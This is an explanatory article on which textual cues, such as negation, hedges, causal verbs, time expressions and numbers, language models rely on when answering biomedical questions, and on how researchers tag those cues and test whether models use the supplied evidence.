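# Which Textual Cues Language Models Rely On in Biomedical Question Answering

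## Biomedical questions, evidence and textual cues

Biomedical question answering is the task of answering questions about medicine and biology by computer. Most systems today use a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The questions come from medical exams, research papers and clinical trials. Many come with an abstract, a trial report or a description of a patient, called the evidence text. A cue is a word or phrase in the input that could affect the answer, such as "not", "caused by" or "after surgery". Cues with the same function form a cue category, such as negation or time expressions.

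A single cue can reverse what a text reports. "The drug did not reduce deaths" and "the drug did reduce deaths" differ only in the word "not", and a model that gives the same answer to both has not used that word, even though one of its answers is correct. Ordinary benchmark scores don't show this, because a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) usually contains only one version of each question. Researchers have to change the text deliberately to find out, and how much they can learn from the change depends on the kind of question.

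### Four question formats

Some research papers have a question as their title, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. In *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) turned such papers into a dataset of yes/no/maybe questions. The model receives the title as its question and the abstract, without its conclusion, as its evidence. In the statin example, the abstract gives atrial fibrillation rates of 16% in the statin group and 33% in the other patients (p = 0.005), and the correct answer is "yes".

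Two medical-degree candidates labeled the questions. They first dropped about half of the titles they looked at because these could not be answered with yes, no or maybe. One annotator then read the whole abstract, while the other read it without the conclusion. They discussed any differing answers and removed the questions on which they could not agree. Of the resulting 1,000 questions, 55.2% are labeled "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". The dataset also has 61,200 unlabeled questions and 211,300 artificial ones, which a program labeled according to whether the paper's title contains a negation.

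A program that ignores its input and always answers "yes" scores 55.2%, so a model with 60% accuracy does little better. The annotator who worked without the conclusions scored 78.0% on the test questions. F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Always answering "yes" gets a macro-F1 of only 23.7 out of 100.

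In PubMedQA, the label "maybe" means that the answer holds under some conditions and fails under others, or holds for only some of the treatments in the question. Cautious wording alone does not make the label "maybe". The statin paper concludes that the drug "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation, and the label is still "yes". In a sample of 200 PubMedQA questions, 96.5% required reasoning about quantities. In 75.5%, the abstract also put the figures into words, such as "significantly lower", so a model might get the answer from either the phrase or the figures, and a tester who edits only one leaves the other in place. In 21.0%, the abstract gave the numbers alone.

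*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a set of exam questions for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions with four options each. In a sample of 100 of them, 98 described a patient. One describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination that began three days ago, and the model must choose the likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct), lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The description contains seven negations ("never", "denies", "negative" and four uses of "no"). Some rule out a competing diagnosis and others are routine. The patient description serves as the evidence text, but the medical facts needed to interpret it must come from the model's training or from a search through textbooks.

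MedMCQA usually supplies no evidence text. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) gathered its 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. An invented example in the same style is "Which vitamin does a patient with scurvy lack?", with the options A, B12, C and D. The average question has fewer than 13 tokens (roughly, words), which leaves little room for cues, compared with about 117 in the English part of MedQA. The dataset is still used in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks.

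Questions in the last format are about what a clinical trial found. For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019), doctors wrote prompts that name a treatment, something to compare it with and an outcome. The model reads the trial report and decides whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. In one trial, infliximab made no significant difference to menstrual pain compared with placebo but significantly increased the use of painkillers. The correct answer for this article therefore depends on the prompt, as it does for 67% of the articles in the dataset, Evidence Inference. A model that reacts to a word like "improved" anywhere in the report will often be wrong, because the word may describe another outcome.

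Even the right evidence sentence may lack an obvious cue. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) reproduces a prompt about whether Tar Wars, an anti-smoking program, affected what participants knew about tobacco. The label is "significantly increased", but the evidence sentence reports only that participants' knowledge "was maintained for four months", which contains a time expression but no word for an increase.

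### From tokens to an answer

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "not" is usually one token, while a rare drug name may take several, and the split varies from model to model. Deleting one word can therefore remove more than one token.

The model then calculates a score for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

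$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. In one of their MedQA systems, Jin and colleagues scored each option this way and picked the one with the highest probability. With a model that writes text, a tester can similarly compare the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" as the next token.

Suppose a model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model answers "yes". If an edit to the abstract lowers the score of "yes" to 1.2, its probability falls to 47%, but the answer stays the same because "no" has only 39%. If a second edit lowers the score to 0.9, "no" leads "yes" by 44% to 40% and the answer changes. A count of changed answers would include only the second edit, although the first caused most of the drop in the probability of "yes".

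Probabilities are harder to use when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of the final "yes" then depends on the reasoning already written, and can be close to 100% however uncertain the answer was before the reasoning. Testers can instead run the question several times and count the answers.

A model can also answer from stored knowledge, which it learned in training and can use without reading the evidence text. PubMed abstracts are public, so a model may have been trained on the statin paper, including its conclusion. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the training data of the medical model m1 overlapped with PubMedQA. To reduce this risk, *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) used questions about drug labels, trials and guidelines published after the training cutoff of the models it tested.

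A model can also learn which answers tend to go with which questions. In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on the trial prompts without the articles. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.78 for their full system, which read the articles. Some PubMedQA scores also come from a version without abstracts. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses 500 such questions, marked with an asterisk, to test whether a system can find evidence by itself. Those scores don't measure how a model reads an abstract it has been given.

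### An invented abstract with five cues

The following abstract describes a fictional trial of a fictional drug, so the result cannot have been in a model's training data. Bold type marks each cue, with its category in parentheses.

> Adults took either belquor or placebo **before heart surgery** (time expression). Belquor **reduced** (causal verb) the rate of atrial fibrillation by **12 percentage points** (number). Serious bleeding was **not** (negation) more common with belquor than with placebo. Hospital stays **may** (hedge) be shorter with the drug.

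Two questions go with it. The first is whether belquor taken before heart surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, and the answer is "yes" if the reader takes the reduction to be statistically significant. The second is whether serious bleeding is more common with belquor than with placebo, and the answer is "no".

It is easy to run together three things about a cue: whether it is present, whether it should matter to a careful reader, and whether it changes the model's answer. A program can settle presence by searching the text, and all five cues are present whichever question one asks. Whether a cue should matter is a judgment about the text and the question together:

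| Cue | Should it matter for atrial fibrillation? | Should it matter for bleeding? |
|---|---|---|
| before heart surgery | Yes | No |
| reduced | Yes | No |
| 12 percentage points | Only if it becomes zero or negative | No |
| not | No | Yes |
| may | No | No |

The table doesn't predict what a model will do, so the tester has to change the cue and run the model again. If the tester removes "not", the answer about bleeding should change from "no" to "yes", and the answer about atrial fibrillation should stay the same. If the bleeding answer doesn't change, the model has missed a relevant cue. If the atrial fibrillation answer changes instead, the model has responded to a cue that is irrelevant to that question. A test that only counted changed answers would treat this error as evidence of careful reading.

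There is evidence that models often don't rely on the information that readers consider important. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to mark which sentences in patient cases were needed for the answer, and compared their marks on 1,300 questions with estimates of which sentences four models relied on. The best match, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, was 65.9%. Some of that overlap would arise by chance, and the estimates of reliance are imperfect. But the mismatches followed a pattern in which models often gave weight to an extreme laboratory value irrelevant to the question and missed less striking details that the trainees had marked.

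Hao and colleagues also propose a more direct measure, the spurious rate. It is the share of a model's correct answers on full cases that become wrong when the sentences the trainees thought unnecessary are removed. A high rate suggests that the model relied on those sentences. The measure works on whole sentences, though, and a sentence can contain several cues.

### Recall questions and reasoning questions

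Textual cues matter less when a question asks for a single fact. Thapa and colleagues estimated how common such questions are in 11 biomedical benchmarks. They called a question reasoning-heavy if it needed several steps of clinical reasoning, a combination of findings or a diagnostic judgment, and knowledge-heavy if recalling one fact or concept was enough. A classifier trained on expert labels put only 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning-heavy group. On 100 held-out questions, it agreed with the expert labels 81% of the time. Medically trained annotators agreed with those labels 79% of the time, so even people find the two groups hard to separate.

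The average combines datasets with very different shares of reasoning-heavy questions. An earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported shares of 65.4% for MedQA, 8.5% for MedMCQA and 4.2% for PubMedQA. MedMCQA supplies a third of the 12,609 questions, and without it the overall share would be about 45%.

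The low figure for MedMCQA can be taken roughly at face value. Answering the scurvy question depends on the word "scurvy" and stored knowledge, and the question has almost no negations or time expressions to edit. If a test found that negation had little effect on MedMCQA, the result would mainly reflect how rarely negation occurs there. In a MedQA case, the answer can depend on what the patient does not have and when the symptoms began, so the same edit is much more likely to matter.

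The classifier counted 4.2% of PubMedQA's questions as reasoning-heavy, yet the dataset's creators found that 96.5% of their sample required reasoning about quantities. The two figures measure different things, since comparing 16% with 33% is reasoning about quantities but not a chain of clinical inferences. PubMedQA's questions are also short, averaging about 14 words, which probably lowers the classifier's count. Reasoning-heavy exam questions tend to be long, and word count alone separated them from the others with 72% accuracy. The low reasoning share is not a reason to leave PubMedQA out of cue tests, because when an answer rests on one comparison in the abstract, a single "not" in that sentence can decide it.

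## Sorting words into cue categories

Before testers can edit a cue, they have to find it, often in thousands of texts. They define each category, collect words that fit it, tag those words in the texts, decide what to do with words that fit two categories, and check a sample by hand. A mistake in any of these steps affects every later result. For example, if a program tags the "or" in "aspirin or placebo" as a hedge, editing that word doesn't test the effect of hedges. Most of the evidence on tagging comes from programs that extract facts from clinical notes and research papers, not from question answering.

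### Defining the categories

Many words have more than one use, so a definition should describe what a word does in its sentence. In the table below, the definitions of negation and hedging follow *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), a collection of biomedical texts in which linguists marked both by hand. The causal definition shortens the one that Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators for *PubMedCausal*, a collection of causal claims from abstracts. The last two are working definitions.

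| Category | What the word or phrase does | Examples | Similar wording that does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Indicates that something does not exist or did not happen | no, without, denies | "gram negative" (a type of bacteria) |
| Hedge | Leaves open whether something is true | may, suggests, possible | "larvae appear two days later" |
| Causal wording | Presents one thing as producing, changing or preventing another | caused by, leads to, reduced | "since 2019" |
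| Time expression | Dates an event, gives its length or places it before or after another | before surgery, for three days | "the following drugs" |
| Number | Gives an amount, rate or difference | 16%, twice | "type 2 diabetes" |

A short word list is enough to start with, but testers should extend it from their own texts. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* describes NegEx, a program that finds negated diseases and symptoms in hospital records. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) read about 1,500 discharge summaries and collected 35 phrases for it. Three of these phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the negations NegEx identified correctly. The remaining cases involve many rare phrases, and by 2011 NegEx had grown to 272 rules, according to *BioN∅T*, a database of negated sentences.

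### A cue and its scope

In "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", the negation cue is "no". Its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, is "infiltrates" (abnormal patches in the lung). The scope doesn't include sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat), which the patient does have. Deleting "no" should change only answers about infiltrates, so a tester needs to know the scope to know which answer to expect.

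NegEx estimates the scope of a negation by distance. After another program marks the names of diseases and findings, NegEx labels a finding as negated if a negation phrase comes before or after it with at most five words in between. It ignores false triggers such as "gram negative" and double negatives such as "not ruled out". In a test on 1,000 sentences, NegEx found 77.8% of the findings that physicians had judged absent, and 84.5% of its negations were correct. (*ClinicalBench*, discussed below, gives NegEx's precision as 94.5%, but that figure is its specificity, the share of non-negated findings it correctly left alone.) A simpler program that extended every negation to the end of the sentence found 88.3% of the absent findings, but only 68.4% of its negations were correct.

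NegEx's five-word limit cuts off the end of long lists, yet it is too long for "no cyanosis and positive edema", where NegEx also negated the edema. NegEx was correct in only 58% of the 24 cases where it relied on "not", compared with 92% of 157 for "no". Chapman and colleagues point out that "This is not an infection" rules out an infection, but "This is not the source of the infection" does not.

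In BioScope, linguists marked scope by grammar instead. They chose the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope, which included the cue. One of their examples, with the cue in bold and the scope in parentheses, is "Stable appearance the right kidney (**without** hydronephrosis)". They counted "cannot be excluded" as a hedge even though it contains "not", because the finding may be present. Some sentences are ambiguous. "No primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism" can mean that there is no impairment, or that there is one but it is not primary. The linguists marked the wider scope in such cases. Dropping these sentences is safer for a cue test, since the correct answer may depend on the reading.

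BioScope has 20,924 sentences from radiology reports, abstracts and full papers. In the abstracts, 13.5% of sentences contain a negation and 17.7% a hedge. A list of cue words made for one type of text can fail on another. For example, "or" was a hedge in 98.1% of its uses in the radiology reports, where doctors write things like "viral or reactive airways disease", but in only 8.9% in the abstracts. A list that works for MedQA's patient descriptions may therefore need changes for PubMedQA's abstracts.

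*Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compares BioScope, which marks cue words, with the Genia Event corpus, which labels whole biological events as negated or uncertain. The two can label the same sentence differently. BioScope suits cue tests better because the tester needs a particular word to edit.

### Words with more than one function

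"Since" gives a time in "since the operation" and a reason in "since the drug lowers blood pressure". It belongs with causal wording if "because" can replace it without changing the meaning. "Following" is harder to sort because "a rash following penicillin" states only an order of events, although a doctor may well suspect a cause. Kunle-John and colleagues told their annotators that order alone is not causation, and that words such as "since" are a reason to look more closely at the sentence. By that rule, "following" is a time expression wherever "after" could replace it.

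"May" is a hedge in "may reduce pain" but gives permission in "patients may take paracetamol". A case-insensitive search for the word will also match the month of May.

Whether "negative" is a negation cue depends on its context. In "negative for pneumonia", it rules out a disease. In "hepatitis A negative", it reports a test result that implies the disease is absent, and NegEx missed cases like this. In "negative correlation", it gives a direction and negates nothing. Even when "negative" is clearly a negation cue, its scope can be unclear. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* includes "Diarrhea, nausea negative" in its error analysis of notes from Japanese primary care. Even experts would find it hard to agree on whether the patient has diarrhea.

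"Never" combines negation with time. Saying that a patient has never smoked rules out past as well as present smoking. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) encountered this when they built a general-domain benchmark for *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They made four negated versions of each question, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked whether each version negated the whole original statement and otherwise kept its meaning. Of 126,756 versions, 21,426 failed this check, and 84.29% of the failures used "never", which means that more than half of all the "never" versions failed.

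The model's usual objection was that "never" added a meaning about time, as in "What is never the capital of India?" Yoon and colleagues describe the model as a strict judge, but when three of the researchers checked a sample, they all agreed on only 71% of the "never" questions. If a tester replaces "not" with "never" and the answer changes, either the negation or the added meaning about time could be responsible. "Never" should therefore be tagged as both a negation cue and a time cue, and its results should be kept separate from those for "not".

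### Causal claims without a marker

A word list misses causal claims that contain none of the listed words. To build PubMedCausal, Kunle-John and colleagues took 30,000 passages of two to five sentences from abstracts that matched the search term "causality". Annotators found causal claims in 3,945 passages and marked 6,491 cause-effect pairs. They labeled 2,395 of the pairs (37%) as implicit, meaning the text has no explicit causal marker such as "due to" or "leads to".

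That share depends on what counts as a marker. The annotators' guidelines list "reduces" and "prevents" as explicit, but the same study's instructions for language models treat "X increased Y" as implicit. One of the published examples, in which sexual victimization "significantly increased" the likelihood of a psychosis diagnosis, is also labeled implicit. A list that includes "increased" and "reduced" would probably miss fewer than 37% of the pairs. The collection also excludes passages that contain numbers, which removes many trial results, so the share in PubMedQA's abstracts could be quite different.

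Programs that learn from examples also do worse without markers. PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, detected 84.4% of the passages with at least one explicit causal claim but only 49.6% of those where every claim was implicit. Extracting the full cause and effect was harder. The best model tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reached an F1 of 0.24 for exact matches and 0.68 when similar wording also counted. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

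Testers can't use PubMedCausal's labels directly as cue tags. Its annotators skipped "may cause" and "did not cause" because neither phrase asserts that something is a cause. But "cause" is a causal cue in both, and sentences containing them are useful for testing how cues combine. Implicit causal claims often have no single word to delete, so a test based on a word list measures reliance only on marked causal claims.

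### Word lists, trained taggers and language models

A word list applies the same rule every time, and anyone can inspect it. It typically errs by tagging a listed word that has a different function in the sentence. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering on hospital records, used 122 patterns based on NegEx and its successor, ConText. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) introduced ConText to handle past and hypothetical conditions as well as negation. On 189 mentions labeled by physicians, the patterns reached an F1 of 0.970 for negation. In 11 of the 20 errors across all categories, the patterns marked a finding as uncertain because of nearby words such as "likely" or "concerning for", but the physicians considered it present.

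Trained taggers learn from labeled text and can use the rest of the sentence as context. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three taggers on 4,200 radiology reports and obtained F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985. The test reports came from the same hospitals as the training reports, and sometimes from the same patients, which made the task easier.

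Trained taggers can miss most cues in unfamiliar text. *InterView-C* (2026) reports on taggers trained on BioScope and applied to German survey interviews. The tagger trained on abstracts was correct on 94% of the words it tagged but found only 42% of the negation cues. The one trained on full papers found 16%. The test had only 38 cue words. The language had also changed along with the subject, so a tagger trained on abstracts should miss fewer cues in patient descriptions.

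A large language model needs few labeled examples. With ten examples, GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974 on Weng and colleagues' reports, close to the trained taggers' scores. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, a language model missed fewer disease complications than a rule-based negation tool.

The format in which a tester asks for the tags can greatly affect accuracy, at least with small models. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten examples of negation scope from general product reviews, without instructions. Its accuracy was 76.0% when it copied out the words in the scope, 69.8% when it put brackets around them, 32.6% when it gave only the last word, and 0% when it labeled every token 0 or 1. A tester who tried only the last format might have concluded that the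 model could not identify negation scope at all.

Language models can also label the same text differently on a second run, as an older model did in *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients*, so testers should save one set of tags and use it throughout. Giving the model written definitions also helps. In *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o tagged negation and other features in 369,837 general questions. It received a definition of each feature with positive and negative examples, and had to give a reason for each label.

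Watson and colleagues expected tagging errors to make the measured effects smaller without reversing them, which is reasonable if the errors are random. But the errors in ClinicalBench were mostly in the same direction, and a hedge category full of words like "likely" in front of definite findings would measure something other than hedging. In editing tests, a wrong tag usually does more harm than a missed cue because it produces an edit with the wrong expected answer. A missed cue mainly makes the sample smaller and the category look rarer than it is.

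### Resolving overlaps and matching tokens

Some words and phrases fit two categories. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026), for example, includes "unlikely" in both its hedge list and its negation list. The program can match the longest phrase first, so that it tags "cannot be excluded" as one hedge before it looks for "cannot". A single word with two functions, such as "never", keeps both tags. Adjacent cues, as in "may cause", each get their own tag.

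The tags apply to words, but the model processes tokens. A program therefore records where each word and token starts and ends in the text, then gives each word's tag to every token that overlaps it. In "Belquor reduced", the drug name covers characters 0 to 7 and "reduced" covers 8 to 15. A model might split the text into "Bel" (0 to 3), "qu" (3 to 5), "or" (5 to 7) and " reduced" (7 to 15). The last token includes the space before the word, as is common, so requiring exact matches would lose its tag. The token "or" gets no hedge tag because it is part of a name.

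If a language-model tagger returns a rewritten text, that text must be matched to the original. Weng and colleagues told their models to delete the negated passages and leave everything else unchanged. A program then found the smallest set of edits that would turn the original report into the model's version. It replaced the deleted passages with spaces and ignored anything the model had added, so every remaining word kept its original position.

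### Checking a sample by hand

The sample should include sentences with no tags, because missed cues can only be found there. Chapman and colleagues checked 500 sentences that contained none of NegEx's phrases, and physicians judged 19 of the 631 findings in them to be absent. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. If 90 of 100 tags are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 83% to 94%.

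Two people should label the sample separately, since some disagreements come from the definitions and not from the tagger. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. PubMedCausal's annotators agreed on 90% of passages when deciding whether there was a causal claim. Because most passages had none, chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement, so their kappa was 0.48. Their kappa was 0.61 when deciding whether claims were explicit or implicit.

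Negation in radiology reports is much easier to agree on, and Weng and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.957. Hedges are harder to agree on than negation. In BioScope's abstracts, agreement between annotators, measured by F1, was 91.5 out of 100 for negation cues and 79.1 for hedge cues. A hedge tagger that disagrees with one annotator a fifth of the time may be doing about as well as a second annotator would.

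### Tagging the invented abstract

The table applies these rules to the belquor abstract. Scopes follow BioScope's grammar but leave out the cue itself.

| Word or phrase | Tag | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| either … or | None | The two treatments in the trial |
| before heart surgery | Time expression | When the adults took belquor or placebo |
| reduced | Causal wording | Belquor's effect on the rate of atrial fibrillation |
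| 12 percentage points | Number | The size of the reduction |
| not | Negation | "more common with belquor than with placebo" |
| may | Hedge | "be shorter with the drug" |

A word list written for radiology reports would probably tag "or" as a hedge here, even though it is clear which treatments the trial compared. A list of causal markers limited to phrases such as "due to" and "leads to" would miss "reduced", the only causal cue in the abstract.

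## Checking whether the model uses the supplied evidence

Testers should check whether the evidence text affects a model's answers at all before they edit individual cues. If a tester deletes "not" from an abstract and the answer stays the same, the model may have overlooked the word, or it may have answered from stored knowledge. In the second case, no cue in the abstract could have changed the answer, so the tester learns nothing about how the model handles negation.

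### Four versions of the input

The tester gives the model the question alone, then with the full text, then with only part of it, and finally with a text that contradicts what the model probably knows. PubMedQA's question about statins and atrial fibrillation (16% with statins, 33% without) is one example that can be used.

| Input | Answer the input supports | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
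| Question only | None | What the model answers from stored knowledge or by guessing |
| Question and full abstract | Yes | Whether accuracy rises when the model has the text |
| Question and background sentences | None | Whether text without the result changes the answer |
| Question and results sentences | Yes | Whether the results are enough by themselves |
| Question and abstract with the two rates swapped | No | Whether the model follows the text against its stored knowledge |

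A small difference between the first two rows doesn't show whether the model uses the abstracts. A model that gets 75% of questions right without the abstracts and 77% with them may be ignoring them, or it may be using every one but scoring about the same because most of them support the answers it would have given anyway. The altered abstracts distinguish these two cases, provided that the tester changes every statement of the result, in words as well as numbers.

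Each version of the question needs a fresh conversation, because a model can be less likely to follow supplied text after it has answered from stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) showed this with general-knowledge questions, such as who directed a film, and a sentence giving a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when it came with the question, but 85.1% of the time when the model had already answered from stored knowledge in the same conversation. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.4% and 84.0%. A tester who asked the question alone and then added the abstract in the next message would therefore underestimate how much the model uses abstracts.

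The instruction can matter even more. The five models in that study followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The instruction's wording should stay the same in every version that includes a text, and a published result is hard to interpret without that wording.

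In the version where the models had already given an answer, all five were also less likely to abandon it when the fact was about a well-known subject. If the same holds in medicine, a model will be less likely to abandon an answer about aspirin than one about a rarely studied drug, and a test made up of famous trials will understate how much the model usually relies on the text.

### MedGemma and shortened abstracts

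In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) carried out the first three steps on all 1,000 labeled PubMedQA questions. They used MedGemma, Google's family of medical language models, in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They prompted the model to answer in one word "based on the following context". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

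| Text supplied with the question | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full abstract | 45.8 | 38.2 |
| None | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| Results only | 41.9 | 40.0 |
| Background only | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| First half of the words | 13.8 | 23.4 |
| Last half of the words | 44.5 | not tested |

The full abstract raised the 4B model's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, well beyond the margin of error of about 3 points on each score. Most of that gain remained when the model was given only the results. With only the background, it did worse than with no text.

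The rows for the two halves use the labels in the paper's table, but the paper contradicts itself about which half produced the 44.5% score. Its methods section defines "back-truncation" as keeping the final half of the abstract, and the table labels the score "last half of words". The discussion instead attributes the score to keeping the first half, and concludes that the model relies on the beginning of an abstract and that removing the end does little harm.

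The other rows support the table. Abstracts normally run from background to results, so the last half should contain most of the results, and its score of 44.5% is close to the 41.9% for results only. If 13.8% were the score for the last half, the model would have lost 28 points when given some extra text along with the results. The 27B model's scores also fit the table, at 23.4% on the first half and 19.8% on the background. The 4B model scored much lower on the first half than on the background alone, which the table doesn't explain, but the discussion's reading would leave a larger discrepancy. The paper advises shortening retrieved passages by cutting from the end, which would remove the results if the table is right.

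Every score in the table is below the 55.2% that a program gets by always answering "yes". Google reports much higher scores for the same models, 73.4% for the 4B version in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and 77.2% for the 27B version in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). According to the later report, changing the prompt sometimes affected scores significantly. Sadanandan and Behzadan also marked an answer wrong if their program could not parse it. The low scores may therefore be due more to the prompt and the scoring than to how the models read.

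Sadanandan and Behzadan offer a similar explanation for why the larger model did worse. They argue that its written answers understate its knowledge, because it scored 64.5% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead. But that score comes from MedMCQA, so it isn't evidence of what happened on PubMedQA. MedGemma is clearly sensitive to format, since it often changed its MedMCQA answers when the options were reordered.

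The 13.8% accuracy is well below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that partial text misleads the model, but the model may instead have answered "maybe" nearly every time, which is a sensible response to half an abstract that stops before the results. Only 11.0% of the questions have the label "maybe", so this would give a score close to 13.8%. The two researchers report accuracy for this experiment but not how often the models gave each answer. Recording the answers in a repeat of the check would show whether the models were misled or cautious.

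### Cancer trials with reversed results

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) set the text against the models' stored knowledge, which none of those conditions did. It used 250 published cancer trials. Three models had to label each trial positive if it met its primary endpoint (the main outcome it was designed to test) and negative if it did not. This is a classification task, but it is close to Evidence Inference's question of what a trial found.

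The models received the title and abstract, the title alone, or only the DOI, which identifies a paper but doesn't describe its results. For the altered version, the researchers reversed the abstract's statements about the primary endpoint and changed as little else as possible. They also tested this version with the paper's real DOI attached. The table gives accuracy, with the reversed answer counted as correct for the altered abstracts.

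| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed result and real DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Always answering "positive" would score 0.58, and the models scored much higher from titles alone. Few of the titles can have revealed the result, because only 13 of the 250 needed editing when the result was reversed. A model that got those 13 right and guessed "positive" for the others would score about 0.61. The rest of the title-only score must come from weaker hints, such as the type of treatment, or from recognizing the trial.

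The evidence that models can answer from a DOI is weaker. For Gemini and Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.69, which includes the score for always answering "positive". Only GPT-5.2 scored clearly above that baseline. Even a real effect would not prove that the model remembered the trial, because a DOI can also reveal the journal and sometimes the year, and journals may differ in how many positive trials they publish.

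The models could often answer correctly without the abstract, scoring only 8 to 18 points lower with the title alone. But when the abstract reported the reverse of the published result, they gave the reversed answer 96% to 99% of the time. For trials like these, an unchanged answer after a cue edit is therefore unlikely to mean that the model ignored the abstract.

Restoring the real DOI did not change GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Gemini's and Claude's by one percentage point each. Most of the loss came from trials that were negative in reality but positive in the altered text. On these, Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and Claude's from 0.92 to 0.90, a difference of roughly four trials for Gemini and two for Claude. Windisch interprets this as a small influence of stored knowledge. With so few trials, the drop could also be due to chance, and the study did not include a DOI from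 a different paper as a comparison to show whether the real one was responsible.

These abstracts were also easy to follow. They kept their conclusions, which PubMedQA removes, and the researchers edited both the results and the conclusions in every trial, so the models had at least two clear statements of the new outcome. The experiment shows that the models used the abstracts, but not that they would detect one changed word in a single sentence.

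### Replacing the treatment

Another way to take stored knowledge out of play is to keep the results and change the name of the treatment. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a dataset called MedCounterFact in this way. They started with 203 questions from systematic reviews, each asking whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. Each question came with reports of the relevant trials, about two on average. A language model then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with one of four things:

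- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas

Replacing the treatment names produced 809 altered questions, which nine models could answer with "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. With the reports, their answers were much the same whatever the treatment was called. Even when the prompt told the models to be skeptical and choose "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible, the replacements raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. A check of 1,600 responses found no refusals.

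The results for invented words are the most useful for cue testing. No model can have learned what blirbex does, yet the answers stayed close to those for the real treatments, so the models must have taken much of their information from the reports. Replacing a treatment's name doesn't completely shut out stored knowledge, because the rest of the trial stays the same. In one example, "hammer" replaced ibuprofen in a trial of pain relief for children with ear infections. A general model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered that pain relief was higher than with placebo but referred to the treatment as "hammer (ibuprofen)", apparently having inferred the missing drug from the remaining details. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-7B, concluded that the hammer relieved pain.

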